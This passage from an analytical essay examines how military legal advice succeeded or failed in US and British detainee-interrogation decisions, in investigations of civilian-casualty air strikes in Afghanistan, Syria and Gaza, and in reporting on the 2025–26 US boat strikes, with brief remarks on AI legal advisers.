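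Mora then obtained copies of Rumsfeld's approval and Beaver's memo from the Army's general counsel. Army lawyers told him that they had tried to stop the decision and had been advised not to question it further. He went to Haynes that week and said that some of the techniques could amount to torture. He asked whether an interrogator could lock a detainee in a completely dark cell for a month, put him in a coffin, or exploit a phobia until he went mad. The approval set no limits that ruled these out. Mora left the meeting confident that Rumsfeld would suspend the approval.

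Nothing happened for more than two weeks. Early in January Mora heard that the mistreatment was continuing, and he went back to Haynes and warned that the policy could threaten Rumsfeld's position and even damage the presidency. He also left a memo by a Navy judge advocate summarising the objections the services had made in November. On 15 January 2003 he delivered a draft memo of his own, which described most of the techniques in the second category and all of those in the third as cruel treatment at the least and torture at worst. He told Haynes he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard that the techniques had been suspended. Rumsfeld withdrew the approval the same day, 44 days after giving it.

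Mora's legal argument was close to the one the services had already made, but he also had access to the general counsel, evidence of what interrogators were doing, and the threat of a signed document that officials would later have to explain. That threat may not fully explain the reversal. Hill recalled that Rumsfeld had telephoned him some days earlier to ask whether the main interrogation should continue, so the secretary was already having doubts. But the Senate Armed Services Committee records no other lawyer who kept pressing after the decision and got it reversed.

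The withdrawal came too late to protect Mohammed al-Khatani, the detainee in that interrogation. Interrogators had begun on 23 November, before Rumsfeld's approval, and continued until mid-January. According to published accounts, they deprived him of sleep for weeks, stripped him, used dogs against him and made him perform dog tricks on a leash.

The withdrawal also did not recall copies of Rumsfeld's December approval. Someone at Guantánamo had sent the approval to Afghanistan, where interrogators adopted some of the techniques. On 24 January, nine days after the withdrawal, a deputy staff judge advocate there wrote a memo that acknowledged the withdrawal but recommended further methods, including removing detainees' clothes and frightening them with muzzled dogs. Similar methods spread from Afghanistan to Iraq. Subordinates may go on using a permission after a commander revokes it if they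 have already built it into their own procedures.

### The opinion that ended the argument

Along with the withdrawal, Rumsfeld ordered a working group of military and civilian lawyers to study which techniques were lawful. This looked like the full review Dalton had wanted in November. In an early draft from late January, the group adopted the view that death threats and simulated suffocation would probably count as torture.

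Haynes had meanwhile asked the Office of Legal Counsel for an opinion. John Yoo, who would later argue that judge advocates threatened civilian control, wrote it, and his draft arrived within two weeks. At Haynes's direction, the group's leader, Air Force general counsel Mary Walker, told members to treat the draft as authoritative in place of their own analysis. Dalton testified that they "could not argue against" it.

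The final version of Yoo's memo, dated 14 March 2003, concluded that federal laws against assault, maiming and torture did not apply to properly authorised military interrogations of enemy combatants in wartime. If Congress had meant them to apply, Yoo wrote, they would unconstitutionally restrict the president's power as commander in chief. The memo, which the US Department of Justice (2009) has posted, also argues that the conditions the United States attached to the torture treaty kept its international obligations no wider than its own torture statute.

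Mora considered Yoo's opinion a much more sophisticated version of Beaver's brief, with nearly the same conclusions. He also thought it far more dangerous, because it bound the department. Senior lawyers could dismiss a lieutenant colonel's memo as inadequate, as several had, but they could not dismiss an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, even though they found similar faults in it.

The working group used a chart to rate each technique green, yellow or red under different bodies of law. Because Yoo's opinion held that customary international law did not constrain the president, all 36 techniques were rated green in the column for that law. Dalton called the column "absolutely wrong legally" and wanted it deleted because it was embarrassing. In the February draft, waterboarding was the only technique rated red overall, and the draft still recommended approving it.

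The top uniformed lawyers objected in writing. *The JAG Memos on Military Interrogation and OLC's Legal Analysis* (Lederman, 2005) reproduces their memos. In the first, dated 5 February, Jack Rives, the Air Force's deputy Judge Advocate General, complained that the group had relied almost exclusively on the Office of Legal Counsel. He pointed out that Yoo's opinion did not address the Uniform Code of Military Justice, under which the interrogators could face trial. The Judge Advocates General of the Army and Navy and the senior Marine lawyer raised related concerns over the next month. They warned that foreign courts might prosecute Americans whatever the Justice Department said, and that enemies might treat captured Americans in the same way.

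These memos did not change the legal analysis. In the version of 6 March, the group still recommended all 36 techniques, including waterboarding. But on 16 April Rumsfeld authorised only 24, 19 of them from past or current army manuals, and left out waterboarding, stress positions, forced nudity and the use of dogs. Haynes said Rumsfeld knew of the senior lawyers' concerns. Myers had also warned at a meeting in March that some techniques could be illegal depending on how far interrogators took them. The lawyers probably helped to narrow the policy, though the Senate Armed Services Committee could not show which objection persuaded whom.

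They were less successful at keeping it narrow. Rumsfeld's order invited commanders to request additional techniques for particular detainees. In August he approved a plan for Mohamedou Ould Slahi that included sleep deprivation and loud sound, and interrogation records suggest the staff had started using such methods at least a month earlier. Haynes's deputy had also kept the working group's final report from its own members. Mora assumed the group had never finished it, until he saw it mentioned in a televised hearing about a year later.

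The opinion remained in effect until December 2003, when Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told Haynes to stop relying on it. Goldsmith considered it legally flawed and far too broad, as the military lawyers had said in February and March. He could act on that view because he led the office that had issued it.

Legal advice worked better in Iraq, where the issue was a local commander's policy. In September 2003 Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez approved stress positions and the use of dogs for interrogations there. Lawyers at Central Command objected, and within a month he replaced the policy with one that dropped many of the harsher methods. The new policy was still vague about dogs, and the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison took place that autumn. This exchange between two headquarters would probably never have become public without the abuse, and it may be more typical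 of legal advice than anything that happened at the Pentagon.

### Hooding in Iraq

British forces should not have needed a new legal debate about hooding when they invaded Iraq in March 2003. In 1972, after complaints from men interned in Northern Ireland, Prime Minister Edward Heath had banned five interrogation techniques: hooding, noise, wall-standing, sleep deprivation, and deprivation of food and water. Few people in the army seem to have known this when the invasion began. REDRESS's *Mousa inquiry reveals “shameful events” and “corporate failure”* reports Gage's finding that even senior commanders did not know about the ban. The Ministry of Defence had no proper interrogation doctrine from which they could have learned of it.

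*The Report of the Baha Mousa Inquiry* (Gage, 2011) describes how British interrogators handled prisoners in the first weeks of the war. They expected 8,000 to 12,000 prisoners but had about a dozen blindfolds, so guards used sandbags as hoods. The guards left some prisoners hooded in the sun for long periods, sometimes with two bags or bags of woven plastic, and nudged them to keep them awake before questioning. The officers in charge said the hoods were for security, to stop prisoners from seeing the staff and one another. Gage accepted that this was sincere, but found that a wish to prolong the shock of capture was also a reason for the hooding.

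Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Mercer, the senior legal adviser to the British division, objected to the hooding and to what he regarded as stress positions. Gage did not find a policy on stress positions of the kind Mercer feared. Witnesses had seen handcuffed prisoners kneeling in lines, but these were probably new arrivals who could change position as long as they did not stand. Gage called Mercer's determination on hooding "entirely creditable".

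Mercer held that all hooding was unlawful and also criticised goggles and blindfolds. Several other legal advisers, including the senior one at the national headquarters above the division, thought hooding was lawful if it served security and lasted no longer than necessary. Two of them raised no legal objection to keeping prisoners awake for up to the first 24 hours.

Gage faulted at least some of these lawyers for not finding out what the hooding involved before they advised on it, though he declined to criticise them merely for being wrong. Not all of them knew how long it lasted, and some had not heard about the plastic bags. One of them, Major Davies, had supported hooding until he visited the prison camp on 6 April and saw one of the sandbags. He then decided that only a complete ban would do. Beaver's memo had a similar defect, since she approved methods on the assumption that they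 would not cause severe pain. In both cases the lawyers ruled on a description that left out the most important facts. An AI asked whether "hooding for security purposes" is lawful would be in the same position unless it could ask for evidence of what the hooding involved.

### A ban that did not reach the troops

Between 1 and 3 April, both the British commander in the region, Air Marshal Brian Burridge, and the divisional commander, Major General Robin Brims, ordered their forces to stop hooding prisoners. Mercer was one of several officers who had pressed for this, and the orders came in large part because of the threat of a complaint from the ICRC, whose delegates had visited the prisoners. Brims had received conflicting legal advice, and he decided that hooding did not suit the kind of operation he wanted to run without trying to settle the legal question.

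Both commanders gave the order only by word of mouth. Some of Burridge's senior staff did not know he had given it. The division took the national headquarters to mean that hooding was lawful but that the division could ban it.

This confusion was evident on 6 April, when British officials met the ICRC. An official with the equivalent rank of brigadier, whom the inquiry identified only as S034, told Mercer beforehand not to speak. She then defended hooding for security purposes as legal, but said the forces had already stopped doing it. Mercer became so frustrated that he left the room for a time. Gage thought she was entitled to keep him quiet, since the headquarters' lawyers disagreed with him and she did not want a British officer contradicting their view in front of an outside body. Her rank allowed her to decide which legal opinion the ICRC heard, but hooding did not resume as a result.

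The order did not end hooding lower in the chain of command. One officer at the interrogation facility kept hooding prisoners whenever he moved them and called this his interpretation of the order. Gage said he had no right to interpret it that way. The Black Watch, an infantry battalion, also continued hooding. Senior officers could have noticed the warnings. On 5 April ITN, a British broadcaster, showed troops with hooded prisoners, and on 11 April the RAF transported a group of hooded prisoners, one of whom was later found dead. Gage thought the divisional chief of staff should have followed the oral order with a written one, although he made allowance for the demands of the war.

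The division's quick ban on hooding also made officers feel less urgency about asking their superiors in Britain whether it was lawful, and about correcting the doctrine that had allowed the confusion. A formal ruling might have led someone to rediscover the 1972 ban and put it into the army's training. Brims's order dealt with the immediate problem, and Gage thought it unrealistic to expect him to demand a legal ruling in the middle of a war.

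The 1st Battalion of the Queen's Lancashire Regiment arrived in Iraq that summer with the replacement force. Its soldiers had not been on the April conference call, so they could learn of the order only from someone's notes, later orders or training. In September they detained Baha Mousa, a 26-year-old hotel receptionist and father of two, with other Iraqis in Basra. According to JURIST's *UK inquiry* (2011), soldiers hooded and handcuffed the men, held them in stress positions and repeatedly assaulted them. Mousa died after about 36 hours. Amnesty International's *United Kingdom* (2011) notes that the post-mortem recorded 93 injuries and that the inquiry listed heat, exhaustion and lack of food and water among the conditions that had left him vulnerable.

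A better-publicised ban on hooding might not have saved Baha Mousa. No lawyer had said that soldiers could beat prisoners, and the UK government's *Publication of the Baha Mousa Inquiry Report* (2011) gives Gage's finding that brutal acts by members of the British forces led directly to his death. Others who could have intervened did nothing. Gage also concluded that the mix-ups between the two headquarters had no substantial causal role, because the division had banned hooding anyway. Still, soldiers who knew that hooding and stress positions were forbidden would have had a clear reason to report what they saw, before or during the beatings. According to JURIST, some knew about the abuse but lacked the "moral courage" to report it.

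### Rank, timing and the last word on the law

In both countries, lawyers with similar training and the same duties reached opposite conclusions. Beaver belonged to the same corps as the Army's lawyers in Washington, and Mercer belonged to the same corps as some of the lawyers who thought he was wrong. So a force cannot assume that its legal adviser will catch an unlawful plan. Hooding might have stopped sooner if Mercer had been the only lawyer Brims could ask, or gone on longer if it had been one of the others.

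The disagreement was useful to Brims because it made him aware that there was something to decide. An armed force that gave every headquarters a copy of the same AI model would probably lose that warning, because the copies would rarely disagree.

Rank mattered in a less obvious way than the American debate over three-star lawyers suggests. The Judge Advocates General were generals and admirals, but they could not overturn Yoo's opinion. Mercer, a lieutenant colonel whom a more senior official could order to be silent, got most of what he wanted from his commander within days. That commander, Brims, could ban hooding without anyone's permission and without deciding whether it was unlawful. The Judge Advocates General had no commander with that freedom. By the time the American objections reached the working group, the Justice Department had already issued its opinion, and a lawyer who disagreed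 was challenging the government's official view of the law.

The timing of an objection affected what it could achieve. The November memos were sent before Rumsfeld had decided anything, when he could easily have dropped a technique, but Haynes could keep them from him. Mora objected too late to prevent the approval and had to argue against a signed order, though by then he could point to real abuse. The senior military lawyers who wrote in February and March had a second chance to influence a decision before Rumsfeld made it, and the April list suggests they had some success.

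The two systems also failed at different points. In the United States, officials at the highest level answered the legal question wrongly, and their answer carried authority everywhere, while in Britain nobody settled the question. Mercer's advice passed all five steps of the test, since his commander had the facts and a correct objection and acted on it, but British soldiers were still hooding prisoners five months later. The test ends with the commander's decision. Only a few people are needed to carry out a decision about a strike, but the treatment of prisoners depends on every guard on every shift, including guards who arrive after the lawyer and the commander have left.

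## What official investigations found about legal advice on air strikes

Far fewer people take part in an air strike than in guarding prisoners, so a legal objection that convinces the commander will usually stop the strike. In the convoy strike that Jones's interviewee described, the lawyer objected and the commander went ahead anyway. Official investigations of four other strikes that killed civilians point to different failures, and none led to a published finding that a lawyer had warned the commander beforehand.

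### Two fuel tankers near Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in Kunduz province, in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a river sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base, and the fighters brought in people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel. At 1.49 the next morning, American jets bombed the tankers on the orders of the base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein. The dead included two brothers aged 12 and 8, whose father, Abdul Hanan, later took Germany to court.

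The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) sets out what Klein knew. A surveillance aircraft had sent video of the tankers, several vehicles and a large number of people. An informant told the base that they were all insurgents. Klein had a captain call the informant at least seven times, and the informant stuck to this account. Germany's federal prosecutor later treated the video as support for the informant, but it could not show who the people were, because the Taliban dressed like everyone else. The informant was therefore Klein's only source for the most important fact, whether the people were insurgents.

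The surveillance aircraft ran low on fuel, and headquarters would replace it only if troops were in contact with the enemy. At about 1 a.m. Klein declared that they were, although his soldiers were not fighting anyone. Two F-15s arrived ten minutes later. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but Klein refused. He also rejected their advice to use heavier bombs and chose the smallest available.

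Klein told the parliamentary inquiry that he had faced a similar decision on his first day in command, 5 April (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll*, 2010). His troops were actually under fire that day. Aircraft flew low and dropped flares but did not use live weapons, because nobody had clearly identified the enemy, and civilians and farmsteads were at risk. By September he had lost four German soldiers. Insurgents had wounded three more on the day of the hijacking, and nine days earlier a tanker bomb had killed 39 people in Kandahar. He quoted an army regulation warning soldiers that failing to act can weigh on them more heavily than acting wrongly, and said German leaders are expected to act first and report afterwards. An officer trained this way may not think to call a lawyer at one in the morning.

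According to the court, a captain and two staff sergeants were in the command post with Klein. The court mentions no lawyer there or on the telephone. The independence of German legal advisers is useless if the commander does not call them. On this evidence, the process failed at the first of the five steps.

A lawyer might still have approved the strike. The federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010 because the relevant war crime required intent to cause disproportionate harm to civilians, and Klein had expected no civilians. The prosecutor added that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. He also considered it irrelevant whether Klein had broken the rules of engagement of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, because those rules were stricter than the law.

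A legal adviser on duty that night would also have had to apply the rules of engagement. The parliamentary inquiry, which reported in October 2011, found that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated those rules. It concluded that the strike was not proportionate and that he should not have ordered it, but called his decision understandable because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers.

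A lawyer could have challenged the false report of contact and asked why the jets should not make a low pass first. The prosecutor argued that such a warning could have defeated the aim of killing the fighters. That is a good reason only if killing them was part of the purpose. If Klein mainly feared that the Taliban would drive the tankers into his base as bombs, he would have lost little by scattering the people and then destroying the trucks. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion) argued in its dissent from the inquiry's majority that the strike was meant to hit the Taliban hard, not to defend the base.

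Nobody has established how many people died. The European Court of Human Rights reports these counts:

| Who counted | People killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan presidential commission | 99 | 30 |
| United Nations mission in Afghanistan | 109 on a list of possible victims | 74 |
| German federal prosecutor | About 50 killed or injured | Significantly fewer than the Taliban killed |
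| German parliamentary inquiry, citing various reports | 14 to 142 | 14 to 113 |

Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party, used a figure of 113 civilians from interviews in the victims' villages. Germany paid 5,000 US dollars each to the families of 91 people who died and to 11 people who were injured. That was about twice as many as its prosecutor thought the strike had killed or injured.

The European court's Grand Chamber ruled on Hanan's case in February 2021. A majority of the judges held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, but the court found unanimously that Germany had not violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court did not decide whether the strike itself was lawful (Verfassungsblog, 2021). ECCHR, a human rights group that supported Hanan, expressed disappointment in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility in the Kunduz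 airstrike* (2021) but welcomed the ruling's significance for military operations abroad.

A team from Klein's own base was the first to inspect the site, almost eleven hours after the bombing, and found no bodies. Klein took some part in the early interviews. Germany's constitutional court held that further witnesses would not have changed the outcome, because the case depended on whether Klein had been certain that he would harm civilians. The army later promoted him to brigadier general, according to ECCHR's *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case*, and Germany has not given the villagers the official apology they want.

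### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Doctors Without Borders, which ran the hospital, counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff, while the US military's investigation put the number at 30. According to US Central Command, General John Campbell ordered that investigation into his own command, the US forces in Afghanistan.

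The crew meant to attack a different building, which the Taliban had seized from the Afghan intelligence service. Campbell told reporters that November that the aircraft had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing, and that its electronic links had then failed. The coordinates the crew received led to an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that resembled the description. The American officer on the ground who cleared the attack could see neither building.

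The charity had given US commanders the hospital's coordinates well before the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed those coordinates to a headquarters at Bagram. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. Twelve minutes into the attack, the charity reached an officer at Bagram by telephone. The command took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), General Votel, who presented the findings as head of Central Command, said those involved "did not know they were striking a medical facility".

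The failure at Bagram came at the second step of the test, because the force had the decisive fact but did not get it to the people who needed it. Nobody needed legal skill to know that the hospital was off limits, because it was already on the no-strike list. Software could compare two sets of coordinates more reliably than a tired officer could, but that night it would have needed the message that the crew radioed by voice to a busy headquarters.

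The strike involved bad judgement about when force was allowed, as well as wrong coordinates. The investigation found that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and Campbell said that their actions did not fit the threat they faced. Even if the crew had found the right building, someone should have asked what the people inside were doing and whether this justified an attack. A legal adviser who had heard the crew's description could have asked this without knowing that the building was a hospital.

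In the public account, Votel consulted legal advisers after the attack, before announcing his conclusion that it was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes that this conflicts with some interpretations of international law. International judges have sometimes treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and on that view the crew's ignorance would not by itself rule out a war crime. The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible administrative or disciplinary action, but none of them faced a criminal trial.

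### The lawyer who reported the Baghuz strike

In March 2019 the last fighters of the Islamic State group were holding out in a camp at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, that also held many women and children. On 18 March a US jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd there, followed by two 2,000-pound bombs. The public learned of the strike from a *New York Times* investigation in November 2021.

A secretive special operations task force had called in the strike to protect the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia allied with the United States. The military calls this collective self-defence. Huntley explains that it carries particular risks because US troops are often not with the partner force and cannot check its reports. The defence secretary or the president must authorise the use of force to protect a partner, but commanders can delegate that authority. Several studies found these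 strikes especially dangerous for civilians in Syria.

According to the *Times*, officers at the air operations centre in Qatar did not know the strike was coming. They were watching the camp through a high-definition drone camera and were stunned when the first bomb fell. The task force had been using a different drone with a poorer picture. An alarmed intelligence officer called over Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, the Air Force lawyer on duty.

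Korsak had no chance to advise against the strike, so for him the process failed at the first step. The task force could have consulted a lawyer of its own, but a lawyer who saw only the task force's pictures would have missed what the officers in Qatar could see. The task force might have learned what those officers saw if the two headquarters had spoken before the attack.

After the strike, Korsak did what the rules required. He ordered the crews to preserve their video, told his superiors that the strike might be a war crime, and said that regulations required an independent investigation. He also reported it to the Air Force's criminal investigators. One investigator replied that the office would probably not look into it, because it usually investigated civilian deaths only if they might attract heavy press coverage or a local outcry, or if sensitive images might get out. Korsak then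 went to the Defense Department's inspector general, whose inquiry stalled. In 2021, more than two years after the strike, he sent the details to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The task force had investigated its own strike and found it lawful. When the *Times* asked about the strike, Central Command acknowledged that it had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians. It could not say whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians, partly because women and children in the camp had sometimes taken up arms.

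Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a review by General Michael Garrett, whose findings the Pentagon summarised in May 2022. Garrett concluded that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians and wounded another 15 civilians. He found no violation of the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement. He judged that the ground commander had reason to believe the allied force was in danger, had tried to avoid harming civilians, and had relied on information that turned out to be partly wrong. But he criticised several levels of command for failing to follow reporting rules after the strike, which had delayed the investigation. He found no intent to hide the strike and recommended no punishment.

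The new count is hard to assess from outside because the published summary does not give the evidence for each person. Garrett classified all the men killed, along with one child, as fighters, and the one woman killed as a civilian. That may be correct, since most of the men still in the camp by then were probably fighters. But Central Command had earlier been unable to classify most of the dead.

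Korsak had claimed only that there might have been a war crime and that someone independent should investigate. Garrett's findings do not support the suspicion of a war crime, but they largely support the complaint about procedure. After the 2009 Kunduz strike, the German armed forces' chief legal officer informed civilian prosecutors the same day, and they opened a preliminary investigation within three days. That inquiry ended without charges, but it did not depend on an officer in the chain of command agreeing with the lawyer, whereas Korsak had to keep looking for someone who would listen.

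### The one-ton bomb in Gaza City

Late on 22 July 2002, an Israeli F-16 dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in a crowded district of Gaza City. It killed Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, along with an assistant and 13 civilians, most of them women and children. The dead included Shehadeh's wife and daughter and several members of a family living next door. Israel blamed Shehadeh for attacks that had killed hundreds of people, and officials said they had called off earlier attempts to kill him because civilians were with him.

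By February 2002, according to a *Haaretz* report that month, Israel's military lawyers had advised that the army could kill suspected organisers of attacks under certain conditions, including that it could not arrest them and that the purpose was to prevent future attacks. A commander who relied on this general advice would know that Shehadeh was a permissible target, but not whether dropping that bomb on that house at that hour was proportionate, because that depended on who was sleeping nearby.

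In 2003 Israeli activists asked the country's Supreme Court to order a criminal investigation into the strike. The government eventually agreed to an inquiry and in January 2008 appointed a special commission, which the retired Supreme Court justice Tova Strasberg-Cohen later led. The commission reported in February 2011, more than eight years after the strike, and found no suspicion of a crime. It concluded that the harm to civilians was disproportionate in hindsight, but that the people who planned and approved the operation had neither intended nor foreseen it. It blamed failures to gather and pass on intelligence about the civilians around the target. The planners had believed the structures beside the house were empty.

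According to these findings, the failure occurred at the second step. They include much less about the lawyers' role that night, so it is unclear whether anyone asked a legal adviser about the size of the bomb. If someone did, the adviser was presumably told that the neighbouring structures were empty, and might well have approved the bomb on that basis.

The decision can reasonably be criticised for more than poor intelligence, because the planners knew they were dropping a ton of explosives on a residential district at around midnight, when people are at home. A careful lawyer could have asked, without any secret information, how anyone knew that the neighbours were out. The less the planners knew about the civilians nearby, the stronger the case for using a smaller bomb or waiting for another night. They had a counterargument, that a smaller bomb might have left Shehadeh alive to organise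 more attacks, but a lawyer could have tested that judgement too.

### Was the problem facts or law?

The four strikes seem at first to support the idea that legal review fails mainly because lawyers are absent or misinformed and seldom because they get the law wrong. The German case provides the strongest evidence for absence as a cause. Missing or mistaken facts played a part in all four strikes. None of the investigations published a legal opinion as flawed as Beaver's memo on interrogation.

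However, the investigators had a reason to look for factual mistakes. In three of the cases, the authorities ruled out a crime largely because those responsible neither knew nor intended that they would harm civilians as they did, and Garrett also emphasised what the ground commander had believed. An armed force that wants to protect its officers will therefore prefer to describe a bad strike as a factual mistake. That may be true, as it clearly was when the gunship crew picked the wrong building, but outsiders should expect armed forces to give this explanation more often than it is true.

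The distinction is also less clear than it sounds. Under the rule of precautions, it is partly a legal question whether one informant is enough, or whether planners may assume a building is empty. A lawyer who accepts the staff's facts without asking about them has also made a legal mistake. In Kunduz in 2009 and in Gaza City, the most useful legal advice would have been to get better information, or to choose a method that did less harm if the information was wrong.

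How much better access to a lawyer would help depends on what the lawyer asks. If Klein had telephoned a lawyer who asked only whether the people on the sandbank were insurgents, he would have said yes and probably received approval. A lawyer who asked what else supported the informant's account might have learned that nothing did. An AI legal adviser could ask every strike cell such questions at any hour, but staff who want quick approval may learn which answers get it.

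The legal consequences can also discourage commanders from asking such questions. A commander who hears a lawyer's doubts and strikes anyway is easier to prosecute than one who never asked, because the doubts become evidence of what the commander knew. The duty to take precautions is supposed to stop commanders from protecting themselves by not asking. In practice it required little, since the German authorities accepted seven calls to the same informant as sufficient care.

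Huntley suggests that commanders make protecting civilians an explicit objective of every operation before anyone consults a lawyer. This would give analysts a reason to study the neighbours as well as the target. It would have helped most in Gaza City, where the planners had time to look. It would have helped less in the tanker strike, although it might have made Klein more willing to accept the low pass.

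### Armed forces as their own investigators

All four findings come from institutions with a stake in the outcome. Campbell ordered an investigation of his own command, and Garrett was a serving general reviewing other officers' conduct. Two of the three members of the Israeli commission had held senior posts in the army or the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. The German parliamentary inquiry was more independent of the army, but its members divided along party lines, and the parties in government had sent the troops to Afghanistan or supported the mission. The findings may still be accurate. The military's own investigators documented the missed match at Bagram even though this embarrassed the command, and Garrett confirmed failures that Central Command would have preferred not to publicise.

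Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to learning about legal advice. The two ISAF reports on the tanker strike are classified. The committee heard part of Klein's testimony in secret session, and the published transcript omits names and some passages. The Pentagon released only a summary of Garrett's review, and the US report on the hospital strike is about 3,000 pages long but heavily redacted. Governments are especially likely to withhold a lawyer's advice to a commander, because it can be both classified and legally privileged. If a published account doesn't mention a lawyer, that is therefore weaker evidence that nobody consulted one than it would be in an ordinary workplace investigation.

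Like the detention inquiries, these investigations cannot show how often legal advice fails, because they covered only strikes that had become public scandals. Garrett's review came only after newspaper reporting, and the Israeli commission only after a court petition.

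## What has been reported about legal advice on the boat strikes and the war in Gaza

Reporters have supplied most of what the public knows about legal advice on the US strikes against suspected drug-smuggling boats and on Israel's war in Gaza. Much of their information comes from anonymous officials, and both governments dispute the most damaging claims. The reports describe senior officials overruling a lawyer who objected, lawyers approving strikes that many other lawyers consider unlawful, and officials deciding without asking the lawyers who would normally review their plans. All three can lead to the same deaths, but officials who never asked for advice can later say that nobody warned them.

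### The campaign against drug boats

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. The administration said they were smuggling drugs for Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. According to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), the attack of 30 November 2026 was the 73rd that the military had disclosed, and the Associated Press put the total death toll at 246 or more. The Washington Office on Latin America, a research and advocacy group, counts 249 deaths, including 23 people who survived a strike but were never recovered. *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* breaks this count down by month. Almost half of the deaths came in the first four months.

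The number of people killed in the boat strikes is easier to establish than their identities. Southern Command, the US headquarters for operations in Latin America, called the six people it killed in November "narco-terrorists" but did not name them. In August 2026, a Pentagon report claimed that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. Officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called this "sickening" and a "joke". Three weeks later, *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) described everyone killed up to then as a civilian.

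The law that applies to the boat strikes depends on whether the United States is in an armed conflict with the gangs. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without trying to arrest them. Outside one, smugglers are criminal suspects, and the authorities may kill them only to protect life. A lawyer reviewing a strike therefore had to decide whether to accept the claim of an armed conflict before considering the usual questions about distinction and proportionality.

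### An objection before the first strike

In August 2025, before the boat strikes began, Southern Command's staff judge advocate reportedly disagreed with the administration's legal position on them, and more senior officials, including some at the Office of Legal Counsel, overruled him. NBC News' *Top military lawyer raised legal concerns about boat strikes* attributes this account to two senior US officials, two senior congressional aides and two former senior officials. According to The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump’s ‘drug boat’ strikes*, he feared that the attacks could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose the service members involved to legal risk.

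The story has six sources, more than most leaked stories, but they may not be independent. Congressional aides and former officials usually learn about a military lawyer's advice secondhand, and several of them could have heard it from the same person. Nobody has published the advice, so it is unclear whether the lawyer called the plan unlawful or warned that a court might find it so.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, "categorically" denied the story, but his denial could be literally true even if NBC's account is right. He said that no Pentagon lawyer "with knowledge of these operations" had raised concerns "to any attorneys in the chain of command" about the strikes "conducted thus far". An objection made in August would have concerned strikes that had not yet taken place, and a lawyer could have raised it with a commander, who is not an attorney. Parnell may simply have meant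 that nobody objected.

The Wall Street Journal and CNN also reported that lawyers inside the department had tried to push back. But Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* describes a Washington Post story in which an anonymous administration official said there had been no dissent among Pentagon lawyers, or on a "restricted" panel of eight lawyers from several agencies. The same story reported that government lawyers who raised concerns had later lost their posts. Both statements can be true only if the official was not counting those lawyers, perhaps because they worked elsewhere in the government.

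The objection also came from a headquarters that did not control the first strike. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, published by The Intercept, cites government officials who said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the order for the campaign in August and kept the authority to approve targets. He gave the go-ahead to Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led Joint Special Operations Command and ran the 2 September operation from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. So even if Admiral Alvin Holsey, the commander of Southern Command, had fully accepted his lawyer's advice, he may not have had the authority to cancel the strike. By contrast, Major General Brims could ban hooding in Iraq because his division held the prisoners.

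Holsey announced in October that he would step down after less than a year in a job that usually lasts about three. He reportedly left after expressing concern about whether the operations were legal. If so, the lawyer may have persuaded the commander he worked for, but that made no difference to the campaign.

### Lawyers whom nobody asked

Many lawyers would normally review a plan of this kind. Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, by a former Navy judge advocate and a former Defense Department lawyer, describes the usual process. The combatant command writes a concept of operations setting out the mission, its purpose and the forces it needs. The National Security Council then brings together senior lawyers from the Defense, State and Justice Departments, the intelligence agencies and the Joint Staff. They decide whether the operation has a basis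 in domestic and international law, while judge advocates check the orders as the staff drafts them.

The article cites reports that lawyers at the combatant command and the Pentagon had no meaningful part in reviewing the boat strikes, but it acknowledges uncertainty about who took part. In Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes* (2025), James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, said he suspected that judge advocates were giving proper advice on weapons and tactics while the administration used the Office of Legal Counsel to override them.

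Leaving out the services' top lawyers would have had some precedent, according to two retired senior military lawyers cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. One said that Judge Advocates General expect to carry out high-level policy, not to help make it. The other said that the Office of Legal Counsel often acts without consulting them, although their experience can be valuable. It is more unusual for the lawyers of the command responsible for the region to have no effective say.

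An adviser can also be consulted without being asked the most important legal question. *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* raises the possibility that military lawyers were told to answer only specific questions and to treat the government's facts or the legality of the campaign as settled. A lawyer with those instructions could check carefully whether a boat was linked to a listed group and whether the missile suited the target, but would not consider whether the crew were lawful targets.

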